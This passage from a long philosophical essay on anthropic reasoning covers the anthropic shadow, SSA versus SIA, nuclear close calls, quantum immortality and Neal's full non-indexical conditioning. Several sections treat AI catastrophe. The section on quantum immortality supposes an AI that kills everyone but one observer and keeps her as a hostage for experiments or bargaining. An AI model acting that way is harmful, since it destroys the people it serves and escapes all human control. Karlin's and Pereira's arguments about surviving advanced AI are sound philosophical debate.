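| | If P is 10% | If P is 50% | Odds in favour of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of surviving all ten periods | 39% | 0.25% | 154 to 1 |
| Chance of a clean record, given survival | 90% | 39% | 2.3 to 1 |
| Chance of both | 35% | 0.1% | 357 to 1 |

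Someone who starts with even odds and uses only the second row will still give the more dangerous hypothesis a probability of 30%. Using both rows lowers that to 0.3%. If nobody could survive an eruption, the second row would be no evidence, but the first row alone would then favor the safer hypothesis by the full 357 to 1.

Survival can be evidence of safety even when nobody could have observed the alternative, though a defender of the anthropic shadow may disagree. Suppose two unmarked rope bridges cross a gorge. On one, 999 in every 1,000 walkers fall, and on the other, one in 1,000 does. You choose a bridge at random, get across, and have to go back. If your survival weren't evidence, you would have no reason to prefer the bridge you had just used. But about half of the people who plan to return by the same bridge survive both crossings, compared with one in 1,000 of those who plan to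 switch.

### Jack, Jill and the dog

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, extends the reply to records that contain some catastrophes. In his example, each generation consists of one person. Jack, who comes late in the line, knows how deadly eruptions are but not how often they happen. He finds that eruptions happened in a fraction f of past generations and none was fatal. Thomas argues that Jack should become confident that the chance of an eruption in a given generation is close to f, just as he would estimate a coin's chance of landing heads from how often it had done so.

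He reaches this conclusion through two intermediate cases. In one, Jacob tosses a coin many times to measure its bias. His dog barks at a known fraction of heads, but this time it never barks. Once Jacob has counted the heads, the dog's silence is equally likely whatever the coin's bias, so he can ignore the silence when estimating the bias.

Jill is a Martian who studies Earth's history from a planet where nobody is in danger. She would have found a fatal eruption if there had been one, so the anthropic shadow doesn't affect her evidence, and she should reason about eruptions as Jacob reasons about heads. Jack and Jill can know all the same facts about the two planets, including that Jack and Jill both exist. The main thing Jack knows that Jill doesn't is that he is Jack, which is equally likely whatever the value of P. So Jack should agree with Jill.

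If Jack learned that P was 1/2, he should expect to find eruptions in only about 1/11 of past generations, which is lower by the factor of 5.5. But if he doesn't know P and finds eruptions in 1/11 of past generations, his estimate of P should be close to 1/11, not 1/2. Before he checks, his late place in the line has already made him confident that P is close to zero, and the eruptions he finds then raise his estimate. Thomas compares ignoring the evidence from his place in the line to relying on a negative medical test without considering how likely the patient was to have the disease.

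Ćirković and colleagues also give a more general model, in which neither the chance of a disaster, α, nor the chance that it is lethal, β, is known. For someone who starts out with no opinion about either and finds k disasters in N periods, the probability of each pair of values is proportional to:

αᵏ(1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵏ × (1 − β)ᵏ

The part that contains α is the usual formula for the probability of a series of coin tosses. It is highest when α equals k/N, the observed frequency, so their own general model supports Thomas.

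He also reconsiders the fish from the pond. The size of the holes in that net didn't depend on which fish lived there. If somebody had designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, its large holes would be evidence that there were no small fish. Our existence is more like a net designed this way, because it depends on how dangerous Earth has been.

### When the shadow returns

Thomas's argument assumes that Jill should match her confidence in an eruption to its known chance. A follower of SSA might not accept this, because the doomsday argument would lead Jill to put the probability of a fatal eruption above its known chance. Thomas rejects the doomsday argument. Its effect also differs from the shadow, because it applies to Jill as much as to Jack.

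Under SIA there is no anthropic shadow, because the expected number of people with a clean record is proportional to 1 − P, however many planets there are. SSA gives the same result if Earth is the only inhabited planet and we leave future people out of the reference class. The blog post *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too* argues against the shadow under SSA.

Many inhabited planets make a difference under SSA. Somebody then survives somewhere whatever P is, and what matters is the share of the reference class that has a clean record. For each person who would live on a planet after the danger, let m be the number of members of the class who exist whether or not the catastrophe happens, such as people born before it. The share is then:

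(1 − P) / (m + 1 − P + PQ)

If m is zero, this is the formula for a clean record given survival, and the shadow applies in full again. If m is large, the denominator hardly depends on P, and the evidence is again close to 1 − P. The table is for a danger that ends either 10% or 90% of civilizations, with even starting odds and no survivors of the catastrophe.

| Rule and reference class | Probability of the 90% hypothesis after surviving |
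|---|---|
| SIA, or SSA with one inhabited planet | 10% |
| SSA with many planets, only people who live after the danger | 50% |
| SSA with many planets, and as many people from before it | 16% |
| SSA with many planets, and ten times as many from before it | 11% |

The universe may well hold many inhabited planets, so under SSA the anthropic shadow depends mainly on who belongs in the reference class. For a recent danger, excluding everyone born earlier would be odd. It would also be hard to say which aliens live at the "same" point in their history as us, because we could count from the formation of their planet or from their first use of language.

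For an ancient danger, m may be close to zero, because nobody who could study the geological record was alive before it. I think this is the best case for the shadow. If someone uses SSA and doesn't count our existence as evidence that the hard steps were easy, then for the same reason they shouldn't count it as evidence that ancient sterilizing catastrophes were rare.

In 2019 Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall calculated that humans would be about a million times more likely to survive 200,000 years if the annual extinction risk were one in 100 million than if it were one in 14,000. They worried that this comparison could mislead if humans needed most of that time to become able to study their past. Thomas applies his own reply here, arguing that we learn about the long wait from biology and history, and that surviving it is still evidence of a low risk.

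### Using a date instead

Someone who accepts the anthropic shadow can still limit how likely ancient dangers are by asking when our planet formed. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, say that Earth's survival alone does not seem to rule out that a typical region of space is sterilized every 10,000 years. They therefore look first at objects whose destruction would not have affected us. For instance, no planet from Mercury to Neptune has collapsed into a black hole, and many very old stars are still intact. This check cannot rule out vacuum decay, which would destroy us at the moment we saw it destroy anything else.

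For vacuum decay, Tegmark and Bostrom use Earth's formation date, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If sterilizing events come at random, once every τ years on average, a region is still untouched at time t with probability e^(−t/τ). To find when inhabited planets formed, they multiply the rate at which habitable planets formed by this probability. With τ at 1 billion years, a planet that formed 3 billion years before Earth would be about 20 times as likely to reach Earth's present age. Nearly all observers would therefore live on planets that formed much earlier than ours.

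| If sterilizing events come more often than once every | Chance of being on a planet that formed as late as Earth |
|---|---|
| 2.5 billion years | below 5% |
| 1.6 billion years | below 1% |
| 1.1 billion years | below 0.1% |

They conclude that such events happen at most about once in a billion years. A planet's formation date isn't subject to the bias because it can differ among survivors. All observers find that their planet has survived, however dangerous the universe is, but in a very dangerous universe most of them find that it formed early. We don't need to know how long observers take to evolve, provided that this doesn't depend on when the planet formed, because the wait reduces the survival chances of early and late planets by the same factor.

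The method still uses a reference class, observers on planets of every age. Someone who compared us only with observers on planets as old as Earth would learn nothing from the date. Thomas thinks this indirect method is unnecessary. If we count 13.7 billion years without vacuum decay as evidence, we can rule out an average interval below about 4.5 billion years at the 95% level, a stricter limit than the 2.5 billion years in the table.

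### The pin and the balloon

Turchin (2022), in *A Pin and a Balloon*, argues that some anthropic shadow remains and that its main danger is that humans might trigger a catastrophe. He imagines a natural nuclear reactor in Earth's core that has an even chance of exploding in any 100 million years and would sterilize the planet. Earth would have had only about one chance in 35 trillion of going 4.5 billion years without an explosion. Even so, the next explosion would probably be many millions of years away, leaving ample time to settle other planets. But a probe that melted its way down to the core might set the reactor off at once, as a pin bursts an overinflated balloon.

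Turchin accepts that SIA counts strongly against extreme shadows, such as vacuum decay every 10,000 years, but he gives several reasons why a weaker shadow would remain. All habitable planets may share some dangers. For example, asteroids and comets may have brought Earth its water and cleared the way for mammals, so there may be no inhabited planets without impacts. Risky planets may also far outnumber safe ones. If 10,000 planets each have a 1% chance of surviving and ten planets are perfectly safe, about 100 risky planets will end up with observers, compared with ten safe ones.

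That example is sound, but it doesn't show a bias. Risky planets outnumber safe ones by 1,000 to one before we take survival into account and by ten to one afterwards, so survival has counted as evidence of safety in the usual way. The remaining pessimism comes from assuming that safe planets are so rare, which would need its own support.

Turchin is most worried about the climate. He argues that Earth's recovery from at least 8°C of warming about 55 million years ago is not good evidence that warming on this scale won't run away. The chance of a runaway may have been 99%, and we could only have evolved on a planet that escaped it. He says that a straightforward reading of the past puts the tipping point between 15°C and 45°C of warming. To allow for the anthropic shadow, he divides these figures by ten, which gives a range of 1.5°C to 4.5°C.

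Nothing in the shadow calculation supports that division. He assumes that fragility rises in proportion to the fall in Earth's remaining lifetime, then applies the factor to temperature. He presents the result as a small chance of a terrible outcome and doesn't claim that the standard climate forecasts are wrong. His better point is that now carbon dioxide is rising unusually fast and the methane deposits under the sea and the permafrost are different. The earlier episode didn't happen under those conditions, which would be a reason for caution even without the shadow.

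### Nuclear close calls

People often apply the shadow to the Cold War. In the version that *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too* criticizes, nuclear war could have destroyed humanity in the 1960s in 99% of possible worlds, and you would still have been born in one of the others.

There have been alarming moments besides those of 1962, 1979 and 1983. In 1961 an American bomber crashed in North Carolina with two hydrogen bombs on board, and a single switch prevented one from exploding. In 1980 a fuel explosion in Arkansas threw a nine-megaton warhead out of its silo. In 1995 Russian leaders had to decide whether a Norwegian research rocket was an American missile. If four such incidents each had a 50% chance of ending in disaster, the chance of getting through all of them would be about 6%.

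Some physicists explain why the universe suits life by supposing there are many universes, most of them lifeless. The same reasoning can explain why we have avoided nuclear war. Suppose there are many Earths with the same history up to 1945, that 95 in every 100 have since had a nuclear war, and that each war left 5% of the population alive. The five Earths without a war then hold slightly more people than the other 95 together. Just over half of the people alive today would have no nuclear war in their past, so our record of avoiding nuclear war would be unsurprising even if deterrence nearly always failed.

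A safer hypothesis, for comparison, is that only five Earths in 100 have had a war. Starting from even odds, ordinary reasoning lowers the probability of the dangerous hypothesis to 5%. Treating ourselves as a random pick from everyone alive today lowers it only to 34%. But that reference class leaves out the people who died before the danger arose, who outnumber those alive now by about fourteen to one. Including them brings the probability back to about 5%. So even on its own assumptions, the nuclear version of the shadow depends on leaving these people out, which is hard to justify.

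Turchin would choose a narrow reference class, because he thinks only people able to reason about the anthropic shadow should count, and hardly anyone could until about 50 years ago. A nuclear war would also kill a disproportionate number of these people, since it would hit the cities with universities. Yet he accepts that the peace so far is evidence about the risk. He says that 75 years of peace favours an average wait of 100 years for a nuclear war over one of 10 or 1,000.

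If wars come at random, the chance of 75 peaceful years is about 0.06% if the average wait is 10 years, 47% if it is 100 and 93% if it is 1,000. These figures all but rule out 10 years and slightly favour 1,000 over 100. Turchin prefers 100 years because, if the wait were 1,000, we would be surprisingly early in it. Dividing each chance by the length of the wait, as a doomsday argument would, favours 100 years over 1,000 by five to one, but SIA cancels that adjustment.

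The close calls also matter. Jack knows how deadly each eruption is, but nobody knows how likely a false alarm or an accident is to start a war. If each of six incidents had an even chance of leading to war, we had a one in 64 chance of escaping them all. If each had a 5% chance, we had a 74% chance of escaping. Our escape is therefore 47 times as likely at the lower figure, so each incident probably had a less than even chance of leading to war. Even at 5% each, though, the chance that at least one would lead to war was 26%.

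Investigators can also study how each incident unfolded. Engineers estimate the risk from a type of reactor that has never failed by working out which combinations of faults would cause an accident. If a single switch was all that prevented a nuclear explosion, we learn that the other safeguards were inadequate, whatever our view of the anthropic shadow.

### Old dangers and new ones

Even without an anthropic shadow, the length of a clean record limits what we can infer from it. If catastrophes occur at a constant rate of μ per year, the chance of none in t years is e^(−μt), which falls to 5% when μ is about 3/t. Rates much higher than 3/t are therefore hard to reconcile with a clean record of t years, but lower rates remain plausible.

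| Length of the clean record | Rate that would leave a 5% chance of it | Chance of catastrophe in the next century at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 years (natural extinction) | 1 in 67,000 per year | 0.15% |
| 80 years (nuclear war) | 1 in 27 per year | 98% |
| 5 years (a new technology) | 6 in 10 per year | almost 100% |

The age of our species is good evidence that nature will not wipe us out in the next century, and only an improbably strong anthropic shadow would change that. But eighty years without a nuclear war are compatible with a very high risk of one, and a few years of surviving a new technology rule out almost no level of risk.

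A long record of survival can help us assess a new danger if very similar events already occur in nature. Tegmark and Bostrom use this reasoning for particle accelerators. According to a safety report they cite, natural collisions would trigger the feared disasters at least 1,000 times as often as accelerators would. If natural collisions sterilize a planet at most once in a billion years, the risk from accelerators is at most one in a trillion per year.

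Cosmic-ray collisions are evidence that collider experiments are safe only if the two kinds of collision are alike in the relevant ways. Turchin cites the physicist Adrian Kent's point that the products of a cosmic-ray collision keep moving at nearly the speed of light, while those of two colliding beams may be at rest relative to Earth. A tiny black hole at rest would have more time to grow. The survival of old stars and planets is therefore weaker evidence that slow-moving products are safe, unless such products also occur naturally.

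Tegmark and Bostrom say that their limit does not cover nuclear war, engineered microbes or other dangers that exist only because of human technology. These dangers have no long natural record, so we have to estimate the risk by studying how they could cause a disaster and what would stop them.

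## The case that most observers live in worlds that succeed

We have faced a new danger only briefly, so surviving it so far is weak evidence that it is mild. A few writers think future population sizes provide better evidence. If civilizations that survive eventually have far more people than those that fail, then most observers live in civilizations that survive, and perhaps we should expect that we do too.

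### Futures full of observers

*Anthropic Shadow Geopolitics* (Karlin, 2025) applies this idea to AI, using the strong self-sampling assumption with a reference class of observer-moments from all possible histories. Histories that end early contribute far fewer of these moments than histories that last, whose inhabitants may also remember or simulate the people of our time. Karlin concludes that we probably live in a history that survives advanced AI, either as the ancestors of its later people or as simulations they run.

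Karlin combines this with pessimism about AI. If machines as capable as people are close, dangerous and hard to make safe, humanity will survive in few of the histories where they are built soon. So he thinks we must take seriously the possibility that a catastrophe short of extinction, probably occurring by the early 2030s, will delay them. One candidate is a terrorist attack that uses an AI-designed disease and turns people everywhere against AI. The other is a war between the United States and China over Taiwan, whose factories make nearly all of the most advanced chips. Karlin guesses that a conventional war would delay such machines by about five years and a nuclear war by several decades. He finds the view hopeful, since the catastrophe would spare humanity something worse, but he offers it as a hypothesis and acknowledges that the sampling rule may be false.

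Karlin claims that survival is probable and that events in the meantime will tend to lead to it. These two claims need separate support. Some writers add a third claim, based on quantum mechanics, that nobody will ever experience anything except survival.

### Using the date

Suppose 1% of civilizations at our stage succeed, and each of these eventually holds a million times as many observers as one that fails. For an observer who has no idea when she lives, the chance of being in a successful civilization is:

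0.01 × 1,000,000 / (0.01 × 1,000,000 + 0.99) ≈ 99.99%

But we know that we live before the outcome. Successful and failed civilizations have equally many people who live before it, so the million drops out:

0.01 × 1 / (0.01 × 1 + 0.99) = 1%

SIA cancels the doomsday argument in the same way. Under SSA, if only one history is real, the doomsday argument still applies and lowers the chance to about one in 99 million. To get 99.99%, Karlin has to count the observers in every history and also ignore what we know about our place in our own history.

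In a post on quantum immortality, Miller and Turchin suggest a way to justify ignoring your position in history. Perhaps you should treat yourself as a random pick from whole histories, giving more weight to histories with more observers, and not adjust again for when in that history you live.

They compare this to the Sleeping Beauty problem. Researchers put a woman to sleep and toss a fair coin. On heads they wake her on Monday only, and on tails they wake her on Monday and on Tuesday, after erasing her memory of Monday. On the proposed view, she gives tails a probability of 2/3 when she wakes, because tails leads to more wakings. She keeps it at 2/3 when she learns that it is Monday.

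A commenter on the post objects that she could lose all her money this way. The researchers can wait until Monday night to toss the coin, so she would be giving an untossed fair coin a 2/3 chance of landing tails. If she paid $60 for a ticket worth $100 on tails, she would lose $10 on average. Likewise, if everyone who lived before their civilization succeeded or failed bet on success at these odds, 99 in every 100 would lose.

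### Copies of the present

The date does not rule out people who wrongly believe that they live now. In the comments on *Quantum Immortality*, a defender of the optimistic view concedes that knowing your present age normally cancels the shift, and gives simulated copies as the simplest exception. If each successful world also holds k copies of our present moment, then:

P(we are in a successful world) = 0.01(1 + k) / (0.01(1 + k) + 0.99)

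The table gives this chance for several values of k, along with the chance of being one of the original people in a successful world.

| Copies per successful world (k) | Chance of being in a successful world | Chance of being an original in one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 9 | 9% | 0.9% |
| 99 | 50% | 0.5% |
| 9,999 | 99% | 0.01% |
| 1 million | 99.99% | 0.0001% |

Only the copies support the optimistic conclusion, since the size of the later population doesn't appear in the formula. Memories don't support it either, because someone who remembers our time knows that she lives after it. Optimism therefore depends on successful civilizations running many simulations whose inhabitants are conscious, and Karlin asks whether simulated people would experience anything.

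Even with many copies, the argument gives us less reason for optimism than it seems to. If we are originals, our civilization still has only a 1% chance of succeeding. If we are copies, another civilization has already succeeded, but ours is a simulation with poor long-run prospects. Karlin points out that successful worlds would also simulate people who died before that success, so being in one doesn't guarantee any particular person's survival. The simulators might prefer to study histories that went wrong.

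### Never experiencing failure

In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome of a quantum event happens, each in its own branch of the universe. A formula called the Born rule gives each branch a weight equal to the probability physicists would ordinarily assign to that outcome. Believers in quantum immortality add that nobody can experience being dead, so a person who faces a deadly quantum event will always find that she has survived it.

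O'Brien's *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* (2025) describes a split among supporters of many worlds. The physicist Max Tegmark accepts that one should expect to experience survival. The physicist Sean Carroll and the philosophers David Papineau and David Wallace think one should expect death just as much as in a single universe. Carroll argues that the branches in which you die are just as real as the others, and that surviving elsewhere does not compensate the versions of you that die. Papineau says a rational person should take every branch into account. People can reasonably care about things they won't experience, such as what happens to their garden after they die.

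O'Brien replies that "What should I expect?" can mean either "What will happen?" or "In which futures will I find myself?" He accepts that the Born rule answers the first question, even when it concerns the asker's own survival. But when someone asks the second, branches without her are irrelevant, just as childless futures are irrelevant when she asks what kind of home she could give a child. According to O'Brien, opponents can reject this only by accepting some hidden essence of personal identity or a brute fact about what it is rational to care about, and Carroll and Wallace want a theory with neither.

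This may be a fair reply about personal experience, but it doesn't support the claim that humanity will probably survive. If civilization has a 1% chance of success, the branches in which it succeeds have 1% of the weight, whatever anyone in them experiences. O'Brien also limits his argument to deaths that occur at the moment of branching, as in vacuum decay. Most imaginable AI disasters would give people some time to learn that they were in a doomed branch.

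O'Brien ends with a story about fusion reactors. The reactors have run for twenty years when physicists discover that they should be triggering vacuum decay so often that everyone has about five minutes to live. Decades more pass safely, and almost everyone stops worrying. He thinks this favours expecting to survive, because it is the attitude people could live with. Perhaps it is, but by then vacuum decay has destroyed nearly all the branches in the story, so the only people left to judge that attitude are the survivors.

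Critics also use self-sampling to argue against quantum immortality. *Looking for answers about quantum immortality* says that almost all the weight of a person's moments falls within an ordinary lifespan, because the branches in which she lives far longer have extremely little weight. A random moment of her life would therefore almost certainly fall within an ordinary lifespan. *Forever and Again*, a defence by Turchin, answers that the strength of this objection depends on what a person cares about and on whether separate timelines can merge. Those considerations may affect how she should feel about the branches in which she lives far longer, but they don't make those branches more likely.

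Surviving in some branch also might not be good, and one person's survival in a ruined world would be far from a great future. *Quantum immortality and AI risk* considers an AI that kills everyone except the observer. It might break down before finishing, leaving her in the ruins, or keep her as a hostage for experiments or for bargaining with aliens. Miller and Turchin add that an observer might age forever without being able to die. *Forever and Again* warns readers never to treat quantum immortality as a reason for suicide, which would devastate other people in any case.

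### A digit of π

Miller and Turchin imagine someone who believes in quantum immortality and fears AI, and ask what she should expect to be the reason she survives. In their thought experiment, you guess the tenth digit of π before going to sleep. During the night a machine tosses seven quantum coins, and you wake up only if your guess was right, which has a 10% chance, or all seven coins land heads, which has a 1 in 128 chance. Similarly, she might think there is a 10% chance that AI is much less dangerous than she fears, and a 1 in 128 chance that humanity will survive by luck if it is as dangerous as she fears. The difficulty of making AI safe may be the same in every branch, like the digit of π, while luck varies between branches, like the coin tosses.

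A commenter on *Quantum Immortality* calculates how likely your guess is to have been right if you wake up:

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 1/128) ≈ 93.4%

But if you were certain to wake up, waking up tells you nothing new, so you should already have been 93% confident before you fell asleep. That is absurd for a blind guess. Another way of counting keeps your confidence at 10%. There is a 90% chance that you guessed wrong, and in that case quantum immortality guarantees that you will survive because of how the coins land. Turchin and Miller (2025), in an article based on the same problem, conclude that combining the two beliefs means rejecting simple Bayesian reasoning or going beyond it.

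The puzzle disappears if you were never certain to wake up. Your chance of waking was then 10.7%, so waking is evidence that you guessed right, and it raises the probability of that from 10% to 93.4%. Thomas treats humanity's past survival the same way in his reply to the anthropic shadow. But you can't use this evidence before you have it. Someone who fears AI can consistently say, "If we survive, I was probably wrong about the danger," and still be just as afraid now.

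The 93.4% can still be useful for some decisions. Miller and Turchin mention long-term investments, which benefit you only if humanity survives. When choosing one, it makes sense to give more weight to worlds in which AI turns out to be less dangerous, because in the others the investment will probably never pay you anything.

### Will events bend towards survival?

Miller and Turchin also consider a stronger idea. If you are going to survive by luck, you might already be seeing some of it, such as a growing risk of war over Taiwan. They call this a "future anthropic shadow", though the original shadow concerns past catastrophes. They admit they haven't proved it, because they don't know how the weight of future branches could affect the present.

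One commenter compares believing in quantum immortality to hearing from a reliable genie that you will become immortal. You should then bet on whatever would help make that happen. For instance, suppose there are 100,000 civilizations like ours, 20,000 are about to have a war, and a war raises the chance of success from 1% to 10%. Then 2,000 civilizations with a war succeed, and 800 succeed without one. About 71% of successful civilizations had a war, so if the genie told you that your civilization would succeed, your estimate of the probability of a war should rise from 20% to 71%.

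We have no such guarantee, and quantum immortality would ensure at most that somebody survives in some branch. For people who live before the outcome, the chance of a war is still 20%. Copies could change this figure too. If each successful civilization ran 99 faithful simulations of its own past, 58% of the people who think they live now would be about to experience a war. The chance would still be 20% for the originals, and only their wars could delay a real AI.

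Karlin looks for traces of this selection in history. Taiwan's chip industry grew out of a bad-tempered visit by American executives in 1968, and he suggests its unlikely rise was perhaps "programmed". But almost any industry has an unlikely history if you look closely enough. A commenter on his essay calls the idea literal magic under a new name.

Turchin replies in the same discussion that we can already see one such miracle. He cites a geologist's account in which the Earth came close to freezing over four times and close to a runaway greenhouse four times, and some last-minute event prevented disaster each time. If this is right, it shows at most that observers should expect to find a lucky past, since they can exist now whether or not the next disaster is averted.

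Turchin also doubts that Karlin's war would be enough. He thinks a five-year delay would add too few observers to matter, and that civilization would have to stay near its present level for about 1,000 years. Even that would not help, because people born centuries from now will know that they live later than we do.

The expected effects of the selection are also unclear. Karlin suspects that a catastrophe would bring dark and conspiratorial politics, and that people might then waste the extra time instead of making AI safe. He concedes that if most surviving worlds got through by building AI quickly, we shouldn't expect a war to delay it. Miller and Turchin say that the selection might instead appear as disappointing progress in AI, or as a safety method that works better than anyone expected. Because the theory is compatible with war or peace, and with fast or slow progress, observing any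 of these gives it little support.

### The same rule against superintelligence

Self-sampling can also lead to the opposite conclusion. In *An Anthropic Argument against the Future Existence of Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence*, Pereira (2017) notes that if mice and other animals are conscious, a random observer-moment would hardly ever be human, because they vastly outnumber us. He therefore weights each moment by how much conscious experience it contains. He compares this to saying that water is more typical of the Earth's surface than land, even though there are more countries than oceans. Human moments might then be typical if our minds are large enough, but there is no agreed way to measure that yet.

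Pereira borrows the philosopher David Chalmers's definition of a superintelligent machine as one that exceeds the most intelligent human by at least as much as that human exceeds a mouse. He argues that if we create one such machine, many will follow, and that if they are conscious, their experience will far outweigh ours. But we should expect our own kind of mind to be fairly typical, so he concludes that these machines probably won't dominate and that we will probably never create them.

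Suppose such machines have a 50% probability of existing before the weighting, and would have a million times as much experience as all humans. If this is the only inhabited world, the weighting reduces that 50% to about one in a million.

Pereira replies to several objections. He argues that a single enormous machine would dominate experience as much as many smaller ones. Future computers might be devoted to simulating people like us, but he thinks a simulated universe must be simpler or slower than the one that contains it, and so would probably hold fewer minds. He admits that simulators could fit in more minds by leaving out most of the surroundings, but sees no reason to think we live in such a world. This is his weakest reply, since a simulation needs only enough detail to convince the people in it.

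He does not identify what would prevent superintelligence. It may be too difficult to build, or humanity may destroy itself first. Like the doomsday argument, his argument counts against almost any great future with a large population, not only one involving machines.

Pereira and Karlin disagree because they use different evidence. Pereira takes into account that we live early in human history and infers that the vast future won't happen. Karlin puts most observers in vast futures and ignores how early we live. Pereira's approach is better in this respect, but it has the usual problems of SSA, such as implying that Adam should be confident that a deer will come.

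The argument also gives no evidence against a future filled with machines that have no experiences. *The Anthropic Principle Tells Us That AGI Will Not Be Conscious*, which its author offers only as a musing, suggests that if AI replaces us and fills the universe, it will probably not be conscious. Such a future could be enormous and still not be good for anyone.

A commenter on that post tests the reasoning with two possible universes. Each contains 10¹¹ humans who eventually build an AI that kills them. In one universe the AI multiplies into 10⁵⁰ conscious minds, and in the other it is never conscious. A human who starts with even odds and reasons by SSA becomes almost certain that the AI will not be conscious, because if it were, only one observer in 10³⁹ would be human. But if both universes exist, half the humans who reason this way are wrong. Under SIA the odds stay even, because both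 universes contain the same number of humans.

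## The case for conditioning on all one's evidence

Under SSA, and in most presentations of SIA, you pretend to be a random pick from some set of observers. Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, argues that this pretence causes the problems and that you don't need it if you apply ordinary probability theory and condition on everything you know.

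When you forecast the weather, you can ignore the name of your kindergarten teacher. In anthropic puzzles it is much harder to tell what is irrelevant, so Neal advises using all your memories. You update on the fact that somebody in the universe has exactly these memories, leaving out only the indexical fact that they are yours. He calls this full non-indexical conditioning (FNC).

You usually lose no evidence if you condition on someone having all your evidence but leave out the fact that you are that person. To show why, Neal imagines an experiment with between 1 and 20 volunteers, each number being equally likely. Each volunteer goes alone into a room and tosses a coin three times, and you get heads, tails, tails. You also know your age, your school and your opinion of rice pudding. Let ε be the tiny probability that a given volunteer matches you in all such respects. The probability that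 one of n volunteers matches you and also gets your sequence of tosses is then about n × ε × 1/8. Only n differs between the hypotheses, so your sequence doesn't affect their relative probabilities, and 20 volunteers are 20 times as probable as one. You would reach the same answer from the fact that *you* were recruited, since a larger experiment was more likely to include you.

### No penalty for a long future

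Your memories include roughly how many people were born before you. Let r be your birth rank and N the total number of humans who will ever live. The probability that the person with rank r has all your other memories doesn't depend on how many people come later. So FNC gives:

P(N | your memories) ∝ P(N) if N is at least r, and 0 otherwise

In Neal's example, humanity either dies out after 100 billion births or settles the galaxy and reaches 100 trillion, with even odds. Under SSA, someone whose birth rank is 60 billion should lower the chance of settling the galaxy to about 0.1%. Under FNC, the chance stays at 50%. FNC also cancels the universal doomsday argument, because it considers how many civilizations reach r people, whatever happens to them afterwards.

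Neal supports the rule with a story that involves no amnesia and no copies. A sailor regularly visits a woman in each of two ports, and tosses a coin to decide whether to have a child with one of them or with both. On heads, he will choose the woman whose city comes first in a guidebook he hasn't read. You are his child, and you know all this except the order of the cities. Your birth was certain on tails and had an even chance on heads, so the probability of tails is 2/3. Your mother would reach the same answer without any theory about observers. If you then learn that your city is listed first, your birth was certain either way, so the probability of tails returns to 1/2.

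Learning that you have a low birth rank is like finding your city listed first in the guidebook. Under SSA, with the sailor's children as the reference class, you would start at 1/2 and drop to 1/3 after reading the listing. You would then disagree with your mother, who has the same information. A follower of SSA can restore the agreement by expanding the class to all humans, which makes the sailor's children a negligible part of it. But this works only because the number of other people doesn't depend on the coin, whereas in the doomsday argument that number is what is uncertain.

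### The taste for populous worlds

The number of observers in the universe, like the number of volunteers, affects how likely it is that someone has your memories. FNC therefore usually gives the same answers as SIA, and it favors populous universes, as the presumptuous philosopher does. It avoids one crude form of this preference, however. If bacteria were intelligent, Earth would hold about 10²¹ times as many observers, but no bacterium could have your memories, so this would not make it more likely that someone has them.

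Neal defends the preference when theories disagree about how densely life occurs. He takes a theory that Ćirković used against SIA, in which planets form only at one special distance from the galaxy's centre. He then adds imaginary creatures that live in the atmosphere of every star. Suppose one star in ten lies at the special distance, and the creatures start with even odds between this theory and one in which planets can form anywhere. Before anyone measures where the Sun is, the creatures in its atmosphere notice people on Earth. That observation is ten times as likely if planets can form anywhere, so they now favour the second theory by ten to one. When they learn that the Sun is at the special distance, the odds return to even.

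Under FNC and SIA, we and these creatures get the same odds at each stage, and Neal thinks we should agree with neighbours who share our evidence. He concedes that followers of SSA can also agree with the creatures if both use a reference class that includes both groups. But the odds then depend on how many creatures live in each star, which seems irrelevant to where planets form.

Neal has no such defence when theories disagree about the size of the universe. If one theory implies 10²⁴ galaxies and another 10¹², and they are otherwise alike, FNC favours the larger universe by a trillion to one. He replies that nobody has a sound basis for assigning prior probabilities to such theories, so this result doesn't clearly refute FNC. This reply is weak because not knowing which priors to assign is a poor reason to be nearly certain that the universe is the larger one.

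FNC also supports some pessimism because the sky looks empty, for much the same reason as SIA does in Olson and Ord's model. Nobody could have your memories if another civilization had taken over Earth or made itself known. In one of Neal's examples, the average estimate for a factor such as the chance of avoiding self-destruction falls from 11% to about 9%. Neal contrasts this mild shift with the doomsday argument, but the shift is mild largely because his prior already puts the factor between 4% and 25% with 95% probability. Olson and Ord's rule, which divides the prior by the probability itself, would produce the same drop here. Their rule drastically lowered estimates of humanity's chances when applied to much wider priors.

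A more basic difficulty arises if the universe is so large that somebody else probably has exactly your memories. Neal estimates that human brains can hold at least 10³⁰'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ different sets of memories, whereas even on generous assumptions the observable universe would hold only about 10⁴² observers in its whole history. So the universe could be enormously larger than the part we see without causing this difficulty. But if it is infinite, somebody has your memories whichever theory is true, so your memories, including those of scientific measurements, are not evidence for any theory. Neal advises ignoring the problem for now, as everyone does in daily life. That is awkward for a method meant to help choose between cosmologies, since many cosmologists take an infinite universe seriously.

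### Putting the random pick back

Brewer and colleagues took their inspiration from Neal but think that FNC leaves something out. Their full indexical conditioning (FIC) considers a reasoner called Alice and multiplies two probabilities:

P(Alice exists and is selected) = P(Alice exists) × P(Alice is selected | she exists)

The first factor is Neal's. The second is normally 1/N, where N is the number of observers. Brewer and colleagues don't believe that anything literally selects people. They imagine a professor who writes a program to analyse its user's memories but can't predict which of the N observers will use it.

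In their treatment of the doomsday argument, Alice has birth rank k, and ε is the probability that the person with that rank has all her other memories. The likelihood of a total N is then:

ε × 1/N if N is at least k, and 0 otherwise

The doomsday shift from 5% to 98% therefore returns in full. The 1/N penalty, which Brewer and colleagues consider modest, is modest for totals a few times larger than k but not for a population that fills a galaxy.

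Olum multiplies by N for Alice's existence and by 1/N for her having a particular rank, and FIC multiplies by another 1/N for her being selected. The dispute is therefore about whether her being selected is a further fact about her, beyond her existence and rank.

The story of the professor doesn't settle this, because it assumes that exactly one person uses the program, however many people ever live. Olum objected to a similar assumption when he said that believers in the doomsday argument act as if someone had promised them a place. If everybody used the program, the probability that someone with Alice's memories used it would be Neal's factor, without the 1/N.

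FIC is more appealing when the question is how common life is. Suppose there are a million sites, each with the same unknown chance of producing a single observer. FNC weights each hypothesis about that chance in proportion to the expected number of observers. FIC divides by the actual number of observers, which leaves only the probability that at least one exists.

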